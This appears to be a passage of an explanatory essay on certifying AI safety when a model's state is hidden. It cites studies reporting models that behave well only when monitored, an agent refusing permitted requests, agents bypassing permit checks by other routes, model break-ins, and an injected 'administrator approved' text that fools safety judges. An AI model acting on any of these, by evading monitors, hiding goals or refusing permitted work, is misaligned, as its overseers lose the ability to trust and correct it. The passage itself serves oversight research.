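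Monitoring real use avoids the artificial settings of a test, but a model can still respond to signs of supervision. In samples of OpenAI's traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable. OpenAI is concerned that a model might behave well only when it believes it is being monitored. An operator's records all come from monitored use. They could still reveal the problem if they included enough conversations in which the model wrongly believed it was unmonitored, but the operator would have to identify those conversations to work out how the model behaves when it holds that belief.

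### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it can distinguish two models whose answers are identical. If the model that pays invoices writes "the approval system is down, so nobody will check", the company learns something it couldn't learn from the payment alone.

The chain of thought comes from the model under examination, so, unlike a thermometer reading, its value as evidence can change with every new version. Suppose a company gives a 1% probability to its model having a dangerous disposition, and that a review of the model's reasoning would reveal such a disposition 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2%. If a review of the next model would reveal the same disposition only 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers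 the probability from 1% to only 0.6%, even though the two reports would look the same.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The finding rests largely on adversarial evaluations in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra avoids detection in ordinary use. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

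The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This could be because Astra misbehaved about half as often, or because about half as large a share of its misbehaviour was detected. OpenAI's separate alignment tests support the first explanation, and nothing OpenAI reports suggests that detection fell by half. But telling the two apart from flag counts would require measuring the detection rate again for Astra.

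Future designs may make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' reaction to Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, networks that pass data through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Several of the experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

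Developers can also make the evidence less reliable by using it in training. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, they may remove the bad disposition or only the written signs of it. OpenAI warns of this problem for both the chain of thought and probes, and is using the reasoning it can still read to check other detection methods.

### How much an alignment assessment shows

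Developers may combine evidence from behavioural tests, records of internal use, written reasoning and the model's activations in an alignment assessment. In 2026 Anthropic argued that it would probably have detected it if its model Claude Mythos Preview had been coherently misaligned, meaning that the model consistently pursued goals its developers didn't intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, agreed that the model was probably not misaligned in this way, but largely because of what it had reason to believe before the assessment. It judged the assessment itself to be weak evidence.

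The key question is how likely the assessment was to detect such misalignment if it existed. The figures below show why this probability matters even when both sides reach the same conclusion. They are invented, and neither organisation proposed them. As before, they ignore false alarms.

| | Probability of misalignment before the assessment | Chance that the assessment would detect it | Probability after finding nothing |
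|---|---|---|---|
| Strong assessment | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Weak assessment, reassuring prior | 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

The assessment reduces the probability by a factor of ten in the first row but by less than a third in the second, where most of the confidence preceded the assessment. Someone who only has to decide about this model could accept either argument.

The disagreement matters when a developer assesses its next model. Suppose that model is more capable and its training gives more cause for concern, so both sides start from a 10% probability of misalignment. Another clean result from the same assessment would lower that probability to 1.1% if the assessment has a 90% chance of detecting misalignment, but only to 7.2% if it has a 30% chance. A developer who took the first clean result as proof that the assessment was good could therefore badly underestimate the second model's risk.

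A clean result can't show which detection rate is right, since a sound model would pass either assessment. The developer could estimate the rate by training models with known hidden goals and counting how many the assessment catches. For the estimate to hold, those models would have to resemble the ones that ordinary training might produce. A model with a crude switch, like the Llama model that responded to two system prompts, may be much easier or much harder to detect than one that became misaligned without anyone intending it.

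## Ways to resolve or avoid the ambiguity

An operator who can't tell a safe state from an unsafe one can collect evidence that distinguishes them, or run the system in a way that is safe in either state. Each option has drawbacks and adds an assumption that someone has to justify.

### New sensors and active tests

The obvious remedy for the heated plate is a thermometer, just as an infrared camera solved the problem in the wax experiment. The operator has to buy, fit and recalibrate it, and assume that its reading represents the hottest part of the plate. If the hottest spot can be 8 °C warmer than the spot under the sensor, and the sensor can be wrong by 3 °C, the monitor should approve only readings below 49 °C, which reduces the usable range by 11 degrees.

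An active test provokes a response that differs between the two states. For example, the robot could press a wax pellet that melts at 60 °C against the plate before each heating. Each test uses one pellet and takes a few seconds. The result is valid only if the pellet has had time to melt, and it is out of date once the heater comes back on.

A tester can change one condition in a request to an AI agent and keep the rest the same. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) does this with agents that control household devices by following written instructions called skills. A skill for a living-room camera might explain how to start a video stream and also require the consent of everyone in the home. When developers switch to a more capable model, they may delete instructions the new model doesn't seem to need. If the residents have consented in every test, an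 agent without the consent rule can do just as well as one with it, so the tests can't show whether the rule matters.

Zhan and colleagues paired each permitted request with forbidden versions that asked for the same action on the same device but changed one fact, such as a resident's consent. They tested four models on 12 skills. A pruning procedure that used only permitted requests had removed about 95% of the skills' instructions with little or no loss of performance. With the shortened skills, the models carried out 265 of 432 forbidden requests, compared with 38 with the full skills.

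The method takes a lot of work because people have to go through every instruction and decide which conditions to vary. It also can't reveal problems with conditions nobody listed. This study had the further limitation of using only one wording for each request.

### Checking a random sample

If measuring every heating costs too much, a technician can measure a random sample. This gives an estimate of how often the plate overheats but leaves the unmeasured heatings ambiguous. The estimate assumes that her measurements are right and that the system behaves the same way whether or not she is there. If the robot heats more gently whenever it detects a technician, her sample will make the system look safer than it is.

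Random checks are also inefficient when the unsafe state is rare. If one plate in 400 overheats, the technician has to measure about 20,000 plates to find 50 hot ones. An operator may therefore prefer to run a cheap, imperfect detector on every case and use a smaller number of careful checks to measure its errors.

### Correcting a probe's flag rate

For AI models, a probe can serve as such a detector. It can sometimes distinguish two conversations whose visible text doesn't show the difference. But it makes mistakes, and when the target state is rare, most of its flags may be false.

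Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If $p$ is the true share of conversations in the unsafe state, the expected flag rate is

$$q = \text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p).$$

Srivastava solves this equation for the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

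A company might use a probe for deceptive intent that flags 1.2% of its chatbot's conversations. With 80% sensitivity, the estimated true share depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.5% |

More traffic won't show which row is right, because every row predicts the same flag rate. With a million conversations, the company would know to within about 0.03 percentage points that the probe flags 1.2% of conversations, but not whether any of them involve deception.

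Cases with a known answer can settle the question. To measure a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company needs around 38,000 conversations that resemble its real traffic and are known to be free of deception. Checking the flags themselves may take much less work. If the specificity is 98.8%, none of the flagged conversations are real cases. If it is 99%, about 17% are, so a review of 20 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

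Checking only the flagged conversations doesn't measure the probe's sensitivity, because the cases it missed are among the unflagged ones. At 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity, only about one in 2,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case.

All of these checks require a way to establish the truth without the probe. A reviewer may be able to confirm that a model lied about a file it had deleted, but may have no independent way to confirm a hidden intention. In that case, developers can only test the probe on models with planted goals, which has the same weakness as testing an alignment assessment that way.

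*Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes combining a probe with two other kinds of internal evidence. One is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. The other is a comparison of the model before and after training. Patching helps because a probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect on behaviour. But all three methods could share the same error if researchers developed them on the same artificial examples.

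### Staying safe without knowing the state

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely while the state remains ambiguous: excluding the unsafe state by design, allowing only actions that are safe in every possible state, or handing over to a certified fallback. All three would work for the heated plate without a better camera.

To exclude the unsafe state, an engineer can fit a heater too weak to overheat the plate. If each watt warms the plate by at most $r$ degrees above the room temperature, then

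$$T_{\max} = T_{\text{room}} + r \times \text{power}.$$

If the workshop never gets hotter than 35 °C and $r$ is at most 0.4 °C per watt, a 60-watt heater can't take the plate above 59 °C, so the engineer no longer needs the pictures to enforce the limit. But the engineer has to choose the heater for the worst conditions, which restricts the robot on ordinary days. With the room at 20 °C and $r$ at 0.3, the same heater reaches only 38 °C, so the robot can't do a job that needs 50 °C. The 59 °C maximum also depends on nobody fitting a stronger heater, the plate having no other source of heat, and $r$ never rising above 0.4.

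With a stronger heater, the monitor can still approve actions that are safe in every state it can't rule out. If $C$ is the set of possible states, these actions are

$$A_{\text{common}}(C) = \bigcap_{x\in C} A_{\text{safe}}(x),$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions that are safe in state $x$. If the plate could be at 40 °C or 80 °C, this set includes leaving the heater off but excludes turning it on.

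The monitor can approve more heating if it can narrow the range of possible temperatures. For example, the operator might know that the plate is between 20 °C and 50 °C and that a minute of heating adds at most 5 °C. One more minute is then safe at any temperature in that range. After that the plate could be at 55 °C, and another minute might take it to the limit, so the monitor has to refuse until the plate has had time to cool. This slows the robot down, because it has to treat every plate as the hottest one possible. Even if a plate started at 20 °C, the robot would have to wait after one minute of heating.

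The range of possible states has to contain the true values of all the relevant quantities at once. Wan and colleagues point out that if a monitor combines 95% intervals for 13 independent quantities, there is only a 51% chance that all 13 contain their true values.

When the monitor can't approve any proposed action, it can switch to a fallback that engineers have certified separately. For the plate, this could be a relay that disconnects the heater. The engineers have to show that the relay works and acts soon enough. If stored heat can warm the plate by another 3 °C after the power goes off, the relay has to open before the plate reaches 57 °C. Disconnecting the heater when the plate is at 80 °C limits the damage but is too late to prevent a violation of the constraint.

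The fallback interrupts the robot's work, and some systems have no simple way to stop safely. A plane can't safely switch off its engines in mid-air, and doctors can't assume that withholding treatment is safe for a patient who may be seriously ill.

If the monitor calculates the approved actions by a fixed rule, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's set of possible states, and $\eta$ is the probability that the engineers' design-time safety argument fails. If $\Gamma$ is 1% and $\eta$ is 0.1%, the chance of a violation over the whole run is at most 1.1%.

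This bound holds for any AI model that proposes the actions, so a developer can replace the model without redoing the safety argument. If the new model is worse, the monitor will refuse more of its actions. But the monitor can't relax its checks when the model reports high confidence, since a bad model could then get any action approved.

Wan and colleagues note that their list of three options is complete only if the operator will not deliberately accept any risk. An operator who tolerates a small chance of overheating can also act on a base rate, if there is good evidence for that rate.

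### No way around the check

Wan and colleagues' bound assumes that the AI system can't act without the monitor's approval. If the robot can also turn on the heater through a maintenance port, a perfect monitor won't keep the plate safe. If the robot uses the port for 2% of its actions and half of those are unsafe, at least 1% of all its actions are unsafe.

Complete mediation means that every path to a protected effect, such as heating the plate, passes through one checked point. Zhan and colleagues trace the principle to work on computer security in the 1970s. They also explain why logs can't establish that a system has complete mediation. The monitor's log records only the requests that reach the monitor, so it looks the same whether the robot never uses the maintenance port or uses it every night.

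*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies how to authorise high-risk AI actions, distinguishes the rule that an action needs a valid permit from whether every component capable of carrying out the action requires one. An agent might get around the rule through an administrative interface, another tool, a password it already holds, or a component that doesn't check permits. To rule this out, the operator has to examine the system's design, list every component that can produce the effect, and close any path that bypasses the permit check. An overlooked path to the open internet made the break-ins by Anthropic's models possible.

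Zhan and colleagues also measured what happens when a checkpoint enforces the conditions that the shortened skills had lost:

| What the agent received | Forbidden actions carried out (432 requests) |
|---|---|
| Full skill | 38 |
| Shortened skill | 265 |
| Shortened skill, with the conditions written in the prompt | 29 |
| Shortened skill, with a check before the device | 0 |

The zero result mainly shows that the software worked as designed, because the test took place in a simulated home where every action had to pass the check and the check had correct information about consent and permissions. In a real home, whether a consent record was out of date would be another hidden state.

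With the check, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 27 of 36 permitted requests, compared with 34 with the full skill, a bigger drop than the study allowed. The checkpoint didn't block any permitted actions that the model proposed. The model never proposed the missing actions, mostly because it refused. With an added prompt about the model's responsibilities, all four models met both the safety and the performance requirements, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed with one more refusal.

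### Bridge assumptions

A bridge assumption links the observations to the safety claim, but the observations don't establish it. Liu lists three main kinds of bridge for AI agents: tests that cover more real-use conditions, restrictions on how the system can behave, and trusted evidence other than behaviour.

The developer of the agent that starts deleting backups after 20 days could run some tests for 30 days, assuming that nothing new happens after that. Moving the test computer's clock forward would be quicker, but it assumes that the agent's behaviour depends on the clock and not on how much work it has done. The developer could also remove the agent's permission to delete backups, assuming that it has no other way to delete them. The agent's code or a probe could provide non-behavioural evidence, but only if the developer has good reason to trust that evidence.

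Liu argues that without a bridge, behavioural tests are still useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk under conditions like those in the tests, but they don't certify what the system will do under other conditions.

An operator can sometimes monitor a bridge assumption even if the safety constraint is unobservable. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for software. Engineers prove before deployment that a component behaves correctly as long as its environment meets certain conditions, and a monitor checks those conditions after deployment.

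For the plate with the 60-watt heater, a room thermometer can check that the workshop stays below 35 °C, and a meter can check the heater's power. Both readings support the argument that the plate stays below 60 °C, though neither measures the plate's temperature. The argument also depends on the limit on $r$, which is harder to monitor. If dust makes the plate lose heat more slowly, the argument can fail while both readings stay normal.

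Engineers also have to verify that the assumption monitor's alarms correspond to real violations, because Sokolsky and colleagues warn that the software that delivers data to a component may change the data's format. For example, a monitor that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit would raise a false overheating alarm in a cool workshop.

### Reporting a range

If the operator can't justify an assumption that gives a single answer, they can report the range of answers that the data allow. Statisticians call this partial identification. To find the range, the operator calculates the risk in each state consistent with the observations and takes the lowest and highest values.

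For example, a thermometer might record 900 of 1,000 heatings before its battery runs out, with nine cases of overheating. The overall overheating rate could then be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the 100 unrecorded heatings were cases of overheating, to 10.9%, if all of them were.

An operator who can accept a rate of up to 12% can approve the system, because every rate in the range is acceptable. One who needs a rate below 0.5% should reject it. With a limit of 5%, the operator can't tell from the data whether the rate is acceptable, and should withhold approval until they have more evidence.

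Reporting the rate as 1% assumes that the missing heatings were like the recorded ones, which may be wrong if batteries fail more often in the heat. A weaker assumption might be easier to defend, such as that the missing heatings overheated at most five times as often as the recorded ones. The upper end of the range then falls to 1.4%, within the 5% limit. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* builds this choice of assumption into its certificates by dividing them into tiers, each with its own required evidence and stated assumptions.

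The same method works for the probe with the 1.2% flag rate. If tests on known cases show only that its specificity is between 98.8% and 99.2% and its sensitivity between 60% and 90%, the true share of deceptive conversations is between zero and 0.68%. The operator could then certify that the share is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%. This range and the one for the missing heatings leave out sampling error, which would widen both if the operator wanted to predict future rates.

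*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives similar advice about decision policies learned from stored data. If the data don't adequately cover the situations the new policy would meet, the paper recommends estimating a range for the policy's performance and delaying deployment until more data are available.

The main drawback is that the range may be too wide to be useful. If only a colour camera monitors the heated plate, the share of heatings in which the plate overheats could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The method also needs a correct list of possible states, because if the list omits a state, the true value could lie outside the range.

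*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calculates a range of this kind for AI agents with several fallible safety judges. If one judge misses 10% of violations and another misses 20%, both miss between 0% and 10% of violations. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, which is the correct joint miss rate only if the judges' errors are independent. An operator who can tolerate a joint miss rate of at most 5% shouldn't rely on the 2% figure without testing both judges on the same known violations.

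### Certified gates for AI agents

Ray mainly studies a gate that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. In Ray's example, the agent is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. Some rules, such as a daily limit on transfers, depend on facts that the gate can look up. If those facts are correct, the gate can enforce the limit without error. The gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation, because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes.

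Other rules depend on judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information. The gate then relies on a judge, typically another AI model, which scores each action. Ray shows how to choose the score at which the gate blocks an action, using past violations that people have labelled. If an agent takes at most $H$ actions in a task, the operator sets the threshold so that the expected share of violations that get through is at most $\epsilon/H$. Adding up the risk over all the actions gives

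$$P(\text{at least one violation gets through}) \le H \times \frac{\epsilon}{H} = \epsilon.$$

For a 5% limit on tasks with 20 actions, the gate may miss at most 0.25% of violations.

The guarantee holds on average over tasks and over the possible sets of labelled examples, however accurate the judge is. It limits the share of violations that the gate misses, so the gate can't meet the target simply because violations are rare. But the gate could still miss every violation of a particular kind if that kind made up a small share of all violations.

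A poor judge makes the gate block more harmless actions. If its scores are distributed the same way for harmful and harmless actions, a gate that misses at most 5% of harmful actions must block at least 95% of harmless ones.

The method also needs enough labelled violations. With $n$ of them, it can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$, even if the judge catches them all. A target of 0.25% therefore requires at least 399 examples. If there are too few, the gate meets the target by blocking everything. This happened at a 5% target in Ray's tests of 23 judges, which used short instructions instead of real agent actions. Ray set the threshold using half of the 35 violations at a time, so the lowest miss rate the method could certify was just above 5%. With a target of 10%, the gate based on one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

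Ray also describes a version that sets the threshold using whole tasks. This avoids dividing the target by the number of actions, but it limits the share of all tasks in which a violation gets through, so a gate that approves everything meets a 5% limit if fewer than 5% of tasks contain a violation.

Ray's guarantee for single actions assumes that the labelled violations are exchangeable with those that will reach the gate in deployment. This is a serious problem when states are hidden, because people can label only the violations they can recognise, so the labelled sample may omit those that leave no trace.

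Attackers can also make new violations look different from the old ones. Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. An operator who can prove an upper limit on how much an attack raises the miss rate can set a stricter threshold to allow for it. Trying a few attacks doesn't establish such a limit, because a more effective attack may exist.

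The gate can change what the agent does next. Two agents might behave identically without a gate, but after the gate blocks an action, one stops and the other tries a different violation. The operator can't use logs from before the gate was installed to determine which agent they have. Ray therefore recommends running the same tasks with and without the gate.

In 949 such runs under each condition, the strictest gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's actions and reduced task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to the gate's effect on the agent, although ordinary variation between runs might explain some of them.

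## What a deployment assessment can claim

A deployment assessment sets out what the evidence about a system supports and whether the system may run. Operators write such assessments partly because laws require them to monitor, but these laws can require much less than proof that a constraint holds.

### What European law asks for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to monitor their high-risk systems in use. These include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in regulated products. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 72*), monitoring must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime, and the data must "allow the provider to evaluate the continuous compliance" of the system with the Act's requirements.

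A provider can evaluate compliance only if a breach would change the data, though it can collect and analyse data either way. The requirements address risks including bias, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and unpredictable behaviour, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July. With enough labelled data, a provider can track accuracy using a sequential test. But Article 72 sets no error probability for any of these risks, and no rule for data that fit both compliance and a breach.

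The Act defines post-market monitoring more modestly, as detecting problems and then fixing them. An excerpt in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* gives its purpose as "identifying any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions". Article 72 adds an evaluation but doesn't require proof.

Article 72 itself doesn't require deployers to supply data to the provider, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities. A company that sells a system to the police may therefore never receive the records that would show how the system fails in use.

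The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, so formally that article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for AI in some regulated products.

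The duty probably has little effect yet. A provider can't evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list high-risk monitoring among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August. The Omnibus also exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk requirements apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

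Before the Omnibus, the Commission had to lay down a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. One reason the European Union gives is that providers can tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. But providers of similar systems may then monitor different things and produce results that nobody can compare. The Commission could still use the guidance to ask each provider to name the unsafe states that its data can't reveal, which would take little effort.

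A robot that heats a metal plate would probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add matching requirements, including those of Article 72, to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

### Reporting what somebody noticed

Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version by the time the Omnibus became law. In November 2025 it did publish a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can report only the incidents they learn of, so a plate that overheats without a visible sign never appears in the reports.

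Developers of general-purpose models can also follow a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Union states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, under which a company that followed the code would count as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. Companies may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. But following it is evidence about the company's procedures, and a model can break a safety constraint even if its developer follows every procedure.

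### The audit gap

Some laws may assume that developers can prove more than a deployment assessment can show. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments now want evidence for claims that behavioural tests can't support. These include claims that a model has no hidden objectives, does not deceive people, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has limited capacity to cause a catastrophe.

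A model that conceals an objective during an evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it, as with the hot and cool plates. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient to bound bias and robustness, and to show that a model has some capability.

They call a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence has the wrong structure to support it. A fragile claim can still be true. For example, an operator who relies on the colour camera to claim that the plate has never overheated may be right, but the claim is fragile either way.

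Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" for the difference between the access a law assumes and the access that independent evaluators have. They rank access in five levels: the model's outputs, then documents about the model, partial access to its internals, full access to its weights and training data, and finally verification by a state with legal powers. If $A_i$ is the level that the evidence accepted under law $i$ assumes, and $V_i$ is the level that evaluators can reach, there is a gap when

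$$V_i < A_i.$$

They applied this to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and coded each as green (evaluators can check the claims), amber (they could with better access) or red (the necessary access isn't available at scale). None was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mainly tests for things outsiders can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs and demographic bias.

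But the colours don't follow from the definition. Seth and Sankarapu code both California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI models, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act as accepting evidence from outputs and documents, but they mark SB-53 red and Article 55 amber. Several instruments that accept evidence from outputs alone are amber, although evaluators routinely have access to outputs. The colours seem to indicate instead whether anyone could check the claims that Seth and Sankarapu believe each law implies.

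The answer then depends on how one reads the laws. SB-53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to establish the absence of hidden objectives, but acknowledge that a developer can comply without doing so.

| Rule | What it asks for | Detection, reporting or proof |
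|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collect performance data and evaluate compliance | Detection, with an evaluation but no standard of proof |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Reporting |
| California SB-53 | Publish a risk report and disclose critical incidents | Reporting |
| Singapore AI Verify | Run specified tests and complete a questionnaire | Evidence for narrow, measurable claims |

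Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They make a good case that behaviour can't establish certain claims, but their evidence that many laws require those claims is weaker.

### A contract for checking a model's internals

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws specify what behavioural tests can establish, and set one standard for measurable properties and another for the absence of hidden ones. They also want outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute to examine models' internals, using the combination of probes, activation patching and before-and-after comparisons described earlier.

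The proposed pilot is detailed enough for two laboratories to run. The developer states a claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. An independent body sets minimum scores in advance, which the developer can't lower. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the parts of the model identified by patching must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The evaluator tries to reproduce the results inside a sealed computing environment, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails.

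These rules would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient threshold or hide a bad result. But the pilot covers only claims that a test set can settle, such as "the model refuses these requests", which excludes claims like "the model has no hidden objective". A successful pilot would therefore strengthen claims that behavioural tests already partly support and leave the claims that prompted the paper unverified.

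Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible now in sealed environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters as aspirational.

Some evidence suggests that probes can detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of other responses. As with other tests on known cases, these results may not carry over to kinds of deception that nobody thought to include.

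Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that evidence from a model's internals could become a new kind of fragile assurance. A developer might train a model to produce activations that satisfy a probe. They reply that three independent methods are harder to fool than one. They also say governments should ask developers for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

### Safety cases

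A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Defenders of behavioural evaluation point out that aviation and medical-device regulators use such arguments to make decisions without certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures better, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen.

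The argument for the plate with the 60-watt heater is a safety case of that kind, because a reviewer can check each number in it. For an AI model's intentions, there is no known equivalent of the 60-watt limit.

Developers can argue that a system is safe whatever the model's intentions are. Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case of this type in 2025, based on AI control, which uses safeguards around a model to limit the harm it could do even if it were misaligned. For example, if a company's bank rejects large payments without a manager's code, the company doesn't need to know whether its AI agent would attempt an unauthorized one. The argument fails if the agent has another way to pay.

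Seth and Sankarapu see control as a complement to their own proposal, because laws often concern the model itself. But an operator who only needs to decide whether to run a system can often rely on control alone, if the safeguards cover every harm that matters.

Writing out a safety case also exposes the weak step in the argument. The case would list "the model never pursued a hidden objective in 10,000 tests" and "the model has no hidden objective" as separate claims, and state the assumption needed to infer the second from the first. A reviewer can then reject that assumption without disputing any test result.

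### The evaluability gap

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, ask whether the evidence is good enough for the decision that somebody has to make. For a decision $D$ and evidence $E$, they write $\operatorname{Conf}(D\mid E)$ for the degree to which the evidence justifies the decision. An organisation should act only if

$$\operatorname{Conf}(D\mid E) > \tau(D),$$

where $\tau(D)$ is a threshold fixed in advance, higher for decisions that could cost lives. The evaluability gap exists when confidence falls below the threshold. The organisation can then collect better evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision.

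In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and both report that it is 94% accurate. Hospital A introduced the model at random, so it can compare patients treated with and without it. It also logs every time a clinician overrules the model and keeps records that an outsider can audit. Hospital B let clinicians use the model when they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A has the evidence to defend a decision to keep the model.

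Srivastava and Sah present this as a proposition about non-identifiability. Unlike in the impossibility results for hidden states, however, the evidence differs between the hospitals, and only the headline accuracy figure is the same. The proposition follows almost directly from defining confidence as a function of all the evidence, but it is still useful in practice because the decision-maker often sees only the accuracy figure.

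Even Hospital A's evidence leaves some ambiguous pairs. For example, a random rollout can't show whether the model fails on a disease so rare that no patient in the trial had it.

Srivastava and Sah want confidence to be calibrated, so that an organisation that says it is 95% confident is right about 95% of the time. They contrast this with an organisation that says 95% but is right only 65% of the time. Checking calibration requires finding out later which decisions were right. If the plate's operator never learns the temperature, it could report 95% confidence every month for ten years without anybody discovering how often it was wrong. Srivastava and Sah require calibration only where somebody can verify it, which leaves out the hardest hidden states. They also don't give a method for calculating confidence, so their framework is more useful as a list of what to ask for than as a way to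 measure anything.

### Limiting harm without a certificate

Monitoring can prevent a great deal of harm even when it certifies nothing. Srivastava and Sah say it should be possible to disable a system or return it to an earlier version, and the AI Act's definition of monitoring has the same purpose. An operator who notices harm early and can withdraw the system quickly may not need to know in advance that it is safe.

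The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose each harmful failure has an independent probability $d$ of leading to a report, and the operator decides to withdraw the system after the $k$th report. On average, $k/d$ failures happen by then. If the withdrawal takes $T$ days and there are $r$ failures a day, the expected total is

$$\frac{k}{d} + rT.$$

An AI tool might give 20 customers a day harmful advice after a faulty update. If one failure in ten leads to a report, and the company acts on the third report and needs a day to withdraw the tool, about 50 customers get harmful advice. If the company instead relied on a yearly audit, the fault would last six months on average and affect about 3,650 customers.

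If only one failure in 100 leads to a report, the expected number of failures with monitoring rises from 50 to 320. If no failure does, the formula has no upper limit. Monitoring therefore limits harm only if some of the harm is visible, although it needs much less visibility than a certificate does. The operator doesn't have to know $d$ for the rule to work.

If nobody reads the reports for weeks or months, as happened with the records of the Anthropic and OpenAI break-ins, the failures that occur in the meantime add to the total.

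Whether 50 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A shop can apologise to 50 customers who received bad advice about a washing machine, but a hospital can't accept 50 deaths as a way to learn that a system is unsafe. A single catastrophic failure could also happen before the first report. Withdrawing the system would be too late to prevent harms like these, so the operator needs a design that rules them out or strong evidence of safety before deployment.

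### What ends a certificate

A certificate covers a particular system in particular conditions, so it can become invalid even while every instrument reads normal. The most obvious cause is a model update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that current evaluations depend on developers freezing a model's weights before they test and release it. The evaluation then describes the deployed model until the next version replaces it.

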